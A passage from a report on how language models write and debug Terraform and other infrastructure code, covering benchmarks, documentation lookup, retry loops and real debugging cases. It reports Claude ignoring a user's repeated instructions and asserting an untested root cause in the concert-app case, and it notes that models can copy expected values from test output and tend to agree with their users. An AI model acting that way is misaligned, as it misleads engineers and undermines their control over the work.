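  type = string      # no default, so plan needs a value from the user
}
```

An engineer can fix this by supplying a name, and module authors often leave variables open on purpose. The researchers' prompts made the problem more common, because half of them included an example configuration with a modular structure, which led models to declare such variables. Without the example, 185 of GPT-5.4's configurations passed planning, compared with 133 with it.

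There seem to be no scores for writing infrastructure code for any model newer than GPT-5.4. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra among the models released between April and September 2026. *Bench the Weights* (2026), which tests whether agents can debug neural networks, includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, all from November, so the infrastructure scores are about eight months behind.

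The closest result for a slightly newer model is Claude Opus 4.7's 47% on a test of diagnosing faults in live Kubernetes systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the test, and this was the highest score. A model can be bad at tracing a fault through logs and still write good manifests, so this score is weak evidence of how well models write configurations. Today's best models would probably beat GPT-5.4's 62.4%, but nobody has measured by how much.

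### Defects in the benchmarks

Some recorded failures come from mistakes in the tests. Only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference solutions pass `terraform plan`. These solutions don't directly affect a model's score, but the intent policies do. Nekrasov and colleagues corrected 117 of the 458 policies, about a quarter. Some of those 117 contained errors, and others followed the reference solution so closely that they rejected valid alternatives.

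GPT-4's 19.36% success rate was measured on the uncorrected benchmark, so its true rate was probably higher. But the researchers made the corrections by hand and may have made some policies too lenient.

Jouini found another defect in the updated version. In 11 of the 186 tasks, the policy tests for a name that the prompt never mentions. A policy might contain a condition like this one:

```rego
bucket.name == "example"
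```

A model that labels the bucket `reports` fails the task, even if everything else is right. To measure the effect of such requirements, Jouini gave GPT-4o the policies. It then passed 11 of the 14 tasks on which it had failed the intent check even with documentation and retries. The other three tasks had faulty policies, two of which contradicted themselves and one of which checked the wrong part of the plan for a value. Problems with the test may therefore explain all 14 cases in which GPT-4o appeared not to do what the user asked.

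GPT-4o solved 93.0% of all tasks when given the policies. That score is unrealistic for ordinary work, where nobody has a policy to show the model.

At least four more tasks are unsolvable in Jouini's set-up because the configuration has to read a zip file that isn't on the test machine. Together with the 11 naming tasks, they would limit a perfect model to about 92%. It might score slightly higher by guessing some of the names, since Terraform's documentation also often uses `example` as a name.

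Other weaknesses make scores too high. IaC-Eval misses errors that appear only at `apply`. In the CloudFormation study, 42.7% of the templates with correct syntax failed when Amazon tried to deploy them. Many failed because parameter values were missing, which `terraform plan` would have caught, so the failure rate for Terraform is probably lower.

### Searching the documentation

Documentation lookup can be as simple as a text search. Nekrasov and colleagues downloaded the AWS provider's documentation and cut it into pieces of up to 1,500 characters. A program converted each piece into 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It then converted the user's request the same way and added the five closest pieces to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on the repaired IaC-Eval from 27.1% to 52.5%.

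A text search can return a piece of documentation that breaks off in the middle of a list of arguments, and all five pieces may describe the wrong resource type. The researchers therefore extracted the schema from the provider and stored it as a graph, which links each resource type to its arguments and blocks, and each block to its contents. The program still used text search to find relevant resource types, but then took the required arguments and blocks, the names of the optional arguments, and one example from the graph. The score rose to 58.4%. The prompts were hardly longer, at roughly 1,450 tokens, so the improvement came from better information rather than longer prompts.

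This program left out the contents of optional blocks. GPT-4o correctly used one of them, `secondary_artifacts`, which tells Amazon's build service where to store additional output, but didn't know what had to go inside:

```hcl
resource "aws_codebuild_project" "app" {
  # other settings go here

  secondary_artifacts {
    type     = "S3"
    location = "acme-builds"
    # the required artifact_identifier is missing
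  }
}
```

Later versions of the program selected optional elements that matched the request, used clearer descriptions written by a language model, or added the resource types that the selected types refer to.

| Lookup for GPT-4o | Technically valid | Share of valid ones that meet the intent | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Text search | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Schema graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
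| Graph with matching optional elements | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| Graph with rewritten descriptions | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| Graph with related resource types | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical validation, but in the results it is the share of valid configurations that met the intent. The best overall score is 62.6%, although the four graph versions do not differ reliably once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons. Adding related resource types, which lengthened the prompt to about 3,500 tokens, helped with complicated requests but led GPT-4o to overcomplicate simple ones.

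Documentation lookup mainly helped GPT-4o write code that Terraform accepts. Valid code met the user's intent about as often with lookup as without it. However, there is some evidence that text search helped slightly with intent, perhaps because the documentation contains complete examples. On the 134 tasks where GPT-4o wrote valid code both with and without text search, the code met the user's intent more often with text search.

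The same method will probably work less well in everyday use, because the documentation covered only the 199 resource types in the benchmark. The AWS provider has more than 1,000, which gives a search many more chances to return the wrong ones. The search already had trouble finding the right types among the 199. The researchers reviewed ten failed scripts from the version with matching optional elements and traced 70% of the invalid elements to resource types that the search had missed.

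### Letting the model search for itself

In the methods above, the program searches once, before the model starts writing. A model with a search tool can look things up as needed. If a user asks for a database behind a proxy, the model might read about the proxy, see that it needs a role and subnets, and then look those up too. A single search using the user's words might miss the page on roles.

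Models usually access documentation lookup tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. HashiCorp publishes an MCP server for Terraform that lets a model search the public registry and fetch the documentation for a particular resource type.

In Jouini's tests, documentation tools of this kind raised GPT-4o's score from 41.4% to 70.4% and cut the number of configurations that `validate` rejected from 76 to 27. GPT-4o with documentation did better than the much newer GPT-5.4 without it. Jouini did not test GPT-5.4 with documentation, so it is unknown how much a strong recent model gains from lookup.

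Unlike Nekrasov and colleagues, Jouini also saw a clear improvement in intent check results. Of GPT-4o's configurations that got through planning, 94% passed the intent check with documentation, compared with 81% without. A model that searches while it writes may be more likely to find the settings the user mentioned. But the studies also differ in their tasks and policies, so the search method may not explain the difference.

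Jouini compared several kinds of lookup with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

| Lookup for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 42 seconds |
| One search before writing | 32.8% | 54 seconds |
| Model searches through MCP tools | 42.5% | 38 seconds |
| Model searches a stored copy of the documentation | 45.7% | 36 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The comparison with the single search isn't quite fair, because the model in that version also wrote its code in three stages. Still, the model that searched for itself was faster and more accurate.

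Lookup can also make results worse. Tarasova and colleagues let models suggest search terms during their first attempt and, if it failed, gave them the matching AWS documentation along with the error messages. When the models received the full output of the failed tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the second attempt rose from 56% without documentation to 65% with it, but GPT-4.1's fell from 48% to 26%. With short error messages, documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 40% to 46%. Long test output and several pages of documentation together may have been too much for the model.

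### Why a search result cannot show that an argument is absent

A model can confirm that an argument such as `cluster_name` exists by finding it on the documentation page for the right resource type and version. But to recognize an infeasible request, the model has to establish that something does not exist, which requires a complete source.

When the request is for a serverless Kafka cluster with three brokers, a text search returns the five pieces of documentation that most resemble its wording. Some will probably describe the ordinary `aws_msk_cluster` and its `number_of_broker_nodes` argument, which a model may then copy into the serverless resource. Even if a model detects that the pieces about the serverless type don't mention the argument, five pieces aren't enough to establish that the provider doesn't support it there.

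The provider schema is complete, so it settles the question. After running `terraform init`, an engineer or an agent can print the entry for one resource type. The first command below saves the schema to a file, and the second picks out the entry with `jq`, a common program for filtering JSON:

```sh
terraform providers schema -json > schema.json

jq '.provider_schemas[].resource_schemas.aws_msk_serverless_cluster.block' schema.json
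```

If `number_of_broker_nodes` appears nowhere in the output, the installed version does not accept it for that resource type. Another version might, so the schema has to come from the version the engineer will use.

The model also has to see the complete entry. Nekrasov and colleagues stored complete schemas in their graph, but their program copied only parts of them into the prompt, so a name that was missing from the prompt could still be valid. Documentation pages are a poorer source than the schema. When the researchers matched the pages with the schema, they found descriptions for only 77.5% of its entries. Their program missed some descriptions because the pages were formatted inconsistently, but a model that searches those pages may miss them too.

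Even a complete schema generally doesn't record which values Amazon accepts for an argument, only whether it takes text or a number. The instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote for the small model include several rules about accepted values. For example, passwords for users of Amazon's caching service must have 16 to 128 characters, and the MySQL version of the Aurora database needs the engine name `aurora-mysql`, not `aurora`. With these instructions, the small model's score rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. According to Jouini, such limits appear in AWS error messages but not in the provider's documentation. If so, a better search would not have found them.

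### Retry loops

In a retry loop, a program returns the error message to the model and asks for a corrected version. Jouini allowed up to three retries after the first answer, and the models could still consult the documentation. GPT-4o then solved 84.4% of the tasks, and the small model improved from 45.7% to 62.9%.

| GPT-4o on 186 tasks | Fail `validate` | Fail `plan` | Fail the intent check | Solved |
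|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| Documentation | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 |
| Documentation and up to three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |

GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and still failed 16% after four, so hardly any passed on the third or fourth attempt. If a model like GPT-4o hasn't fixed an error after the first correction, more rounds of the same feedback are unlikely to help.

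The loop had an advantage over ordinary engineering work because it continued until the configuration passed the intent check. In ordinary work there is no policy to check the configuration against, so a loop stops at the first configuration that Terraform accepts.

Whether a retry succeeds depends partly on the error message. If a model leaves out a required argument, Terraform names it, and the model only has to add it:

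```text
The argument "engine" is required, but no definition was found.
```

If a model invents an argument, the message names only the invention:

```text
An argument named "broker_count" is not expected here.
```

Terraform's error message shows that `broker_count` is wrong, but not whether the right name is `number_of_broker_nodes`, whether the setting belongs in a different block, or whether it doesn't exist. Terraform suggests an alternative only when a valid name is spelled almost the same. This is probably why invented properties remained the small model's most common error even after retries. Documentation can supply the correct name, so lookup and retries work best together.

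Intent failures rose from 9 to 14 with retries, but the code hadn't become worse. Earlier errors had hidden later ones, and once GPT-4o repaired an invented argument, the configuration could reach the intent check and fail there. A new error message from a later stage usually means progress, although it may also be the first sign that a requirement is impossible.

### Retries against a real cloud account

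The CloudFormation study from June 2025 used a longer loop and deployed every template that passed the preliminary checks. On average, the six models produced a deployable template on the first attempt for 24.6% of the tasks, and within 15 attempts for 74.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 30.2% to 95.5%, while GPT-4o rose only from 22.7% to 55.2%.

Here the models kept improving beyond the second attempt, averaging 51.6% after five attempts and 70.7% after ten. Jouini found that tasks pass almost at once or never, but the two results may not conflict, because the CloudFormation loop gave less feedback at first. The first two times a template failed at a given stage, the model was told only which stage had failed. From the third failure on, it received the error message. The templates were also longer than IaC-Eval's configurations, averaging 155 lines compared with 42, and each could fail separately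 on format, schema and deployment.

The study's better-known result, a 98% success rate with Claude models, depended on help from a cloud engineer, who wrote corrections for the templates that the models could not repair and could consult the reference solution while doing so. The 98% is therefore a better measure of how well a model follows expert instructions than of what it can do alone.

Models also did better when they had the whole conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 4.55 attempts on average with the full history, and 5.41 when given only the original request, the latest template and the latest error. Without the history, it often repeated mistakes it had already corrected.

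For 51 of the tasks, an expert also listed the resources and settings the template should contain, and only 25.2% of the final templates had all of them. But the requests were often vague, so some of the other templates may have been reasonable designs the expert had not thought of.

Tarasova and colleagues gave models one chance to correct their CDK code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 34% to 44% with short error messages and to 64% with the full output of the failed tests. The researchers warn that the full output often contains the exact values the tests expect, so a model can copy the answer without understanding the problem. The 44% is probably closer to what an engineer would see, because engineers usually don't have tests for code that hasn't been written yet.

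A second attempt can succeed by luck even if the feedback is useless. Tarasova and colleagues ran some models several times without feedback, which helps separate the effect of retrying from the effect of the error messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36% of the tasks in at least one of two independent attempts, fewer than with feedback, so the error messages did help it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38% this way and 40 to 41% with feedback, so most of its improvement may have come from trying again.

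### Asking the user before writing the code

Documentation and error messages can't supply requirements the user never stated. In the experiments in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, from April 2026, about 90% of configurations passed `init`, `validate` and `plan` on the first try, and 97 to 99% passed after one correction, but many were still far from what the user had in mind.

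In one of its tasks, the user complains that the database "is getting slow for users in other regions". The reference configuration solves this with copies of the database and a routing rule that divides traffic between them. A cache or a larger server would be just as valid, and either would pass every check.

The researchers' method finds useful questions by comparing several possible designs:

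1. The model writes ten designs for the same request.
2. A program lists where they differ in their resource types, the connections between them, and their settings.
3. The program picks a difference that divides the designs as evenly as possible.
4. The model turns that difference into a yes-or-no question for the user.
5. The program discards the designs that conflict with the answer. When fewer than two remain, the model writes new ones that take all the answers into account.

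To measure how evenly a difference divides the designs, the program calculates its entropy. If a share p of the designs contains some element, the entropy is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

An even split gives 1, the highest possible value. If nine of the ten designs agree, the value is 0.47, and the question is hardly worth asking. The program also alternates between questions about resource types, connections and settings, so it doesn't ask only about one of them.

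With five questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.7 out of 100 for how closely the structure of its design matched the reference, compared with 53.2 when it made up its own questions. Its scores for exact resources and settings were much lower in both cases (32.3 and 26.4), partly because this measure gives no credit for near misses. Increasing the number of questions from five to fifteen also raised GPT-4o mini's structure score from 49.0 to 54.8.

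The simulated user in these experiments always had definite requirements, but a real user may not know whether the design needs a gateway for private servers and may lose patience long before the fifteenth question.

The method could uncover some conflicts in a request. If a user asks for a serverless Kafka cluster with three brokers, the model might generate some designs with a serverless cluster and others with an ordinary one, and the program would then prompt the user to choose. Because the program asks only about differences, it would miss a nonexistent argument that appears in all ten designs, and the user would not learn of the error until Terraform rejected the code.

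## How troubleshooting with a model goes wrong

An engineer who gets an error message often pastes it into the chat. The model suggests a cause and a fix, and they repeat this until something works. This process often succeeds if the configuration has an ordinary bug. If the configuration depends on something that doesn't exist, every fix fails for the same reason, and the engineer and the model may never go back to check that dependency.

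### How a false premise survives

Take the invented annotation `aws-load-balancer-private`, which Kubernetes accepts although no program reads it. A session about it might go like this (the session is made up, but each step is ordinary):

1. The model tells the engineer that the annotation keeps a service off the public internet. The engineer applies it, and the service still gets a public address.
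2. The model suggests that the controller, the program that creates the load balancer, is too old to support the annotation. The engineer upgrades it.
3. The model suggests that the controller lacks permissions. The engineer gives it more rights on AWS.
4. The model explains that AWS can't make an existing load balancer private. The engineer deletes the service and creates it again.
5. The model blames a delay at AWS or an outdated DNS cache. The engineer waits.

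Each explanation is plausible because it is sometimes right. Old controllers do lack newer annotations, and step 4 is true of the real annotation, since AWS doesn't allow a load balancer to be switched between public and internal after it is created. But all the explanations depend on the annotation existing, and none of the fixes tests whether it does. The session also leaves the controller with more permissions than it needs.

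Failed fixes are weak evidence against the premise. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure at first that the annotation exists, and each fix would have a 30% chance of working if it did. After n failed fixes, the probability that the annotation exists is

0.9 · 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 · 0.7ⁿ + 0.1)

The probability that the annotation exists is 76% after three failures and still 51% after six. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an engineer who takes every failure into account could try six fixes and still think the annotation probably exists. Looking it up in the controller's documentation would take a minute or two.

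### Three hours on a permission error

ZenBusiness' *The E-Mail Address that Wasn't* describes a real case from infrastructure code. Claude did the work and wrote the blog post, which no human edited.

The task was to control temporary access to service accounts on Google Cloud. The original plan relied on a field that Google doesn't fill in for service accounts, so it could not have worked. Google's support staff suggested using tags instead.

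Terraform created the tags but could not attach them to a service account. Google returned error 403 and named a missing permission. Claude granted one administrator role and then another, switched to the beta version of the provider, and upgraded the provider from version 6.44 to 7.11. The error stayed the same, although the operation worked in `gcloud`, Google's command-line tool.

Claude then read the provider's source code and found that it passes the account's identifier to Google without checking it. A log of `gcloud`'s requests showed the difference. `gcloud` first looks up the account's numeric ID and sends that, while the Terraform code sent the e-mail address. The fix looked like this, with shortened names:

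```hcl
# before: ends in the e-mail address
parent = "//iam.googleapis.com/${google_service_account.app.name}"

# after: ends in the numeric ID
parent = "//iam.googleapis.com/projects/${var.project}/serviceAccounts/${google_service_account.app.unique_id}"
```

This worked at once, after three hours of debugging. The task had been possible all along, and the mistake was assuming that an e-mail address would identify the account. The error message suggested a permissions problem because, according to Claude, Google couldn't check permissions on an account it couldn't identify.

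Claude concludes that when something works in one tool but not another, the problem is not permissions. That is too general, because `gcloud` and Terraform can be logged in as different users. The three hours and the order of the attempts also come from Claude's own account.

### Two and a half hours during a concert

The second case follows a similar pattern, though it does not involve infrastructure code. Christopher Meiklejohn, a researcher in distributed systems, builds a social app for live music with Claude Code. *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how two features failed during a concert on Saturday 28 March. Users could not change whether they were attending, and the iPhone's lock screen no longer showed the current song.

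| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| A few hours before the show | Meiklejohn releases a new feature that marks visitors as watching from home |
| 8 p.m. | Both older features fail |
| The next half hour and more | Claude reads file after file and proposes theories without testing any |
| After more than an hour | At Meiklejohn's insistence, Claude calls the server directly, and the response reveals a time zone bug |
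| Later | Claude blames a version setting for the lock screen failure, then a plug-in, stored data and a missing method |
| After about two and a half hours | Meiklejohn runs the app from a laptop on a real phone and finds the error in the browser tools |

Blaming the version setting was the clearest mistake. Claude called it the root cause and changed it, although it had not changed since the first day and the lock screen had worked at about 20 shows. The missing method was a better guess. *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that missing methods had caused an earlier failure of push notifications, but that Claude had investigated certificates and access rights instead.

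Meiklejohn's explanation also has a gap. Meiklejohn attributes the lock screen failure to stricter rules in iOS 26, but the version setting limited the lock screen feature to iOS 26.2 or later, so the phone must already have been running iOS 26 at the earlier shows. A smaller update or a change in the app's code could have caused the failure that night. The fix worked either way, but the episode shows that people, too, can blame a software version without testing that explanation.

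Meiklejohn thinks Claude made the crisis worse, and reports more than 30 cases of debugging with the wrong approach during the project. One developer's notes can't show how often this happens to others, or how long the same search would have taken without Claude.

### Models that build on their first guess

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when they receive the requirements gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, including programming and database tasks, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

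Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in parts over multiple turns than when it received the whole instruction at once, and the average loss was 39%. The models could still solve most of the tasks, but much less consistently. Their best results (the 90th percentile over repeated conversations) fell by only 16%, while the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The problem appeared with as few as two turns, and the two reasoning models, which think at length before answering, did no better than the others.

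The models often proposed a complete solution too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then kept building on it. In infrastructure work, an engineer might ask for a Kafka cluster and mention only later that it has to be serverless. A model that has already written an `aws_msk_cluster` may keep adding to it instead of starting again with an `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`.

The simulated user revealed only true information, and by the end had revealed enough to solve the task. Debugging from a false premise should be harder. On the other hand, the models could not test their answers, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

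Researchers do not all agree on the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. It reports that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovers much of the loss. If this is right, restating the goal may help an engineer more than switching to a stronger model.

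### Finding faults in cloud systems

Several recent benchmarks give an agent the logs and measurements from a broken cloud system and ask for the root cause. The best current models do well on some of them. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 faults from eight public datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, each ranked the right component first in about 87% of cases.

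In one of these faults, a Kubernetes Service, the object that directs traffic to containers, was misconfigured and matched no containers, so an online shop's cart could not reach the inventory. The errors appeared in the cart and not in the inventory, because requests no longer reached the inventory. One older agent followed the failed calls to the cart and stopped there. Codex, running the small model GPT-6 Luna, found refused connections to the inventory in the cart's log, checked the inventory's records and named the right cause.

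The stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also more consistent. Over three runs, 7 to 8% of the cases were solved in some runs but not in others, compared with 32 to 36% for agents with GPT-6 Luna. An engineer with a weak model may therefore get a different diagnosis by asking again. More reasoning effort improved results by only two to four percentage points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

Bi and colleagues also found, unlike Laban and colleagues, that agents working over several turns solved more cases than a model that received all the evidence at once. This is probably because each turn gave the agent new data to check its theory against. In Laban and colleagues' earlier study, each turn only added another piece of the instruction.

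Other benchmarks are harder or count different things as correct. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in late November, at 56.2%. An agent scores zero on a task if it misses any root cause, and it loses points for every wrong component it adds. Longer investigations did not help. In the results published in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 needed 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that investigated for too long tended to report symptoms as additional causes.

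*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 754 recorded faults in two Kubernetes systems. An answer had to identify both the component and the type of fault correctly. The best model reached 78% on one system and 68% on the other. In about a third of cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the evidence for it. The researchers reviewed 100 such investigations by several models, and in 73% the agent had stopped at a telling log message without checking the configuration behind it.

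A model can also create misleading evidence. Some agents tested a connection on the wrong port, got a real connection failure and treated it as a symptom of the fault. The same thing can happen in a debugging session if the model suggests an incorrect command and then treats the resulting error as information about the system.

The most direct evidence on agents clinging to their theories comes from *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 5,000 investigations by different agents and classified the mistakes in 154 that reached the wrong diagnosis. An investigation could contain several mistakes.

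| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early theory despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Did not compare with the healthy system | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Dropped a source of evidence after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

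Agents kept an early theory too long in about a third of the failures, but they misread the data much more often. Claude's mistake with Meiklejohn's version setting was failing to compare the system with a healthy one. Failed investigations also took more rounds than successful ones, up to 11 more on average.

A model's diagnosis can sound right without being useful. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly noted that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. The answer still scored high because its wording resembled that of the correct report.

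All of these systems had worked before something broke them. None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent recognises that a configuration could never have worked, which is the harder question for an engineer whose configuration contains an invented annotation.

### Agents with broken tools

An agent can reach a wrong conclusion when a tool fails without an error message. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that used the model gpt-oss 120B to detect, locate or explain faults in cloud systems. The researchers made either the tool for reading logs or the tool for reading performance measurements return empty text.

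The RIVA system divides the work between two agents. One decides what to check and interprets the results, and the other runs the tools. The agents can reach a conclusion about a property of the system being checked only after a set number of different tools have checked that property.

| Share of tasks solved | All tools work | Logs come back empty | Measurements come back empty |
|---|---|---|---|
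| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Faulty tools hardly changed the single agent's average, although the researchers present RIVA as a protection against them. With empty logs, the agent located fewer faults (11.1% instead of 22.2%) but detected more (62.5% instead of 50%), perhaps because it turned to the clearer measurements sooner. RIVA with two checks did better with broken tools than with working ones. The agents attempted each task only five times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

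The results better support checking a conclusion in two different ways, which helped even when all the tools worked. The researchers attribute most of that gain to the division of work between the two agents, but the version with one check has the same two agents and did no better than a single agent. The version with three checks failed because the test system seldom offered three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

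Looking up the load balancer in the AWS console would count as a second check on the invented annotation, whereas running `kubectl` again would only repeat what the engineer wrote.

### How the user's question can hide the problem

An engineer can introduce the false premise without a model's help. An engineer who asks "Why is `for_each` not working in my provider block?" assumes that Terraform supports it there, and a model can answer with a list of possible causes. The engineer could check the premise by asking "Can Terraform repeat a provider block?" Dasu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models seemed to fabricate more often when a request treated the work as already decided.

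Models also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. The software company Numtide spent six months using AI to build a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages an application on a cluster. Its *Writing a Kubernetes Operator in the Age of AI* warns that "AI won't tell you a bad idea is a bad idea" and will build a polished version of it. This is too sweeping, because Claude Code advised against combining the two websites in the DataTalks.Club case.

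Claude's tendency to agree with the user does not explain the two long debugging sessions very well. Claude focused on permissions because of Google's error message, not because of the user. It gave up the theory about the version setting when Meiklejohn objected, but it kept reading code after repeated instructions to look at real data. Nobody appears to have measured how much a user's framing lengthens a typical session.

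### An agent that wrote its own test

Some sessions that begin badly still succeed. MetalBear makes mirrord, a tool that lets developers run code on their own computer as if it were part of a Kubernetes cluster. Some customers could not install the mirrord operator with Terraform because Terraform rejected its schema. Hassan (2025), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Trust AI Coding Agents*, reports that one of the company's best engineers had spent days on the problem without finding the cause.

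Hassan gave Claude a test that generated the schema and ran Terraform's check on it. Claude made two changes, and the test failed both times. Claude then wrote a script that searched the schema for the pattern that caused Terraform to reject it. The original test showed only that something was wrong, while the script showed after each change whether the pattern was still there. Once the script found no more matches, Claude ran the original test again and it passed.

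Terraform's error message started the search, but the fault was in the program that generated the schema, not in a Terraform file. This is a single success, and MetalBear has an interest in such stories because it promotes mirrord for use with AI agents. The script helped because it could disprove a theory within seconds. Claude also started from a human's reproduction of the bug. But being able to test a theory only helps if the agent does it. In Meiklejohn's case, Claude could have queried the database, the logs and the server from the beginning, but it didn't.

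### What breaks the cycle

A good time to question whether the approach can work at all is after the second failed fix. In automated retries, GPT-4o hardly improved after its first correction, and a person who pastes errors into a chat is repeating much the same process by hand.

One way to test the premise is a minimal reproduction, the smallest configuration that contains only the doubtful element. For `for_each` on a provider, this is enough:

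```hcl
provider "aws" {
  for_each = toset(["eu-west-1", "us-east-1"])
  alias    = "by_region"
  region   = each.value
}
```

If a minimal reproduction fails in an empty directory, the engineer can rule out old state, other modules and most permissions within a minute. But it can't show that the feature is impossible in every version. In this case, Terraform's error message describes `for_each` as reserved for a future version, which could easily lead an engineer to try upgrading. Checking an invented annotation would require deploying a small test service and inspecting the load balancer it creates.

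A fresh session removes the earlier guesses. Laban and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model the same information:

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, with all of them repeated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

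Repeating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered about half of the loss, while a new conversation with the full list recovered nearly all of it. The engineer is therefore better off starting a new conversation than writing a summary into the old one.

The new session needs the facts from the old one, such as the versions in use, the exact error messages and the fixes that failed. Without them, the model may repeat mistakes, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the CloudFormation study. The old model's explanations are less useful. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research showing that removing a model's own earlier answers sometimes does no harm. It also cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when shown where it is. But if the engineer copies the false premise into the new session, the new model may accept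 it as readily as the old one did.

An agent can also review its own conclusion if the set-up requires it. Lu and colleagues added instructions requiring agents to look at the available data before starting and to check their answer against the evidence before submitting it. This improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

The most direct approach is to ask the model for the line in the official documentation that proves the feature exists, then open the page and find it. Opening the page is necessary because a model can invent a source as well as an argument. The line must also apply to the right tool, version and resource type. For `aws-load-balancer-private`, the engineer would find a list of annotations that includes the real one.

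The documentation would probably not have saved ZenBusiness much time. It describes the argument as the account's "full resource name", which could equally mean the version with the e-mail address. ZenBusiness got the answer from the working request from `gcloud`.

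## What it costs engineers in time

ZenBusiness lost three hours and Meiklejohn lost two and a half, but these two cases don't show how much time engineers usually lose. Researchers have timed developers with and without AI tools, and several companies have surveyed developers about bugs and outages. These trials and surveys are only indirect evidence, because they don't separate out the time spent on infrastructure code that cannot work.

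### When asking a model saves time

Suppose an engineer can either work from the documentation or ask a model first. Four quantities decide which is faster:

- m, the minutes needed to do the task from the documentation
- q, the minutes needed to ask the model and read its answer
- c, the minutes until the engineer recognises that a wrong proposal is wrong
- p, the chance that the proposal works

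If the proposal works, the engineer has spent q minutes. If it doesn't, the engineer has spent q + c minutes and still needs m minutes to do the task from the documentation. Asking first therefore takes, on average,

q + (1 − p) · (c + m)

minutes. This is less than m if

p > (q + c) / (c + m)

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes using the documentation, while asking an AI tool takes 2 minutes. If the engineer needs 3 minutes to recognise a wrong proposal, asking saves time on average when the chance of success is above about 15%. If the engineer needs two hours, the chance has to be above about 81%. The table shows the average minutes saved per request, with losses as negative numbers. All of these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

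| Chance that the proposal works | Wrong proposal recognised after 3 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| 80% | 21 | 16 | −2 |
| 50% | 12 | −2 | −47 |
| 0% (infeasible request) | −5 | −32 | −122 |

GPT-5.4's first answers solved 62.4% of Jouini's Terraform tasks, which is between the two thresholds. At that rate, asking the model would save about 16 minutes per request if engineers noticed errors after 3 minutes, but lose about 28 minutes if they took two hours. Everyday requests differ from benchmark tasks, but for a model of this quality, how quickly engineers notice errors can determine whether asking saves time.

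For an infeasible request, p is zero, and the loss is q + c regardless of how long the documentation takes to read. With the numbers above, the loss is either 5 minutes or 122 minutes. Recognizing earlier that the request is infeasible can reduce this loss, but a model that writes better code can't, because no code would work. A successful request saves 28 minutes, so one loss of 122 minutes cancels the savings from more than four successful requests. If the model had pointed out the limit and named the page that documents it, the engineer would only have had to check that page, and even the infeasible request would have saved time.

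c depends mostly on which check catches the error. `terraform validate` rejects an invented argument in seconds, while an annotation that has no effect can keep an engineer busy for an afternoon. The model uses the average of c, which a few long sessions can raise considerably. If an engineer recognises nine out of ten wrong proposals within 3 minutes but needs two hours for the tenth, the average is about 15 minutes and the threshold rises from 15% to 37%. Anyone who considers only the typical failure will therefore judge the tool too favourably.

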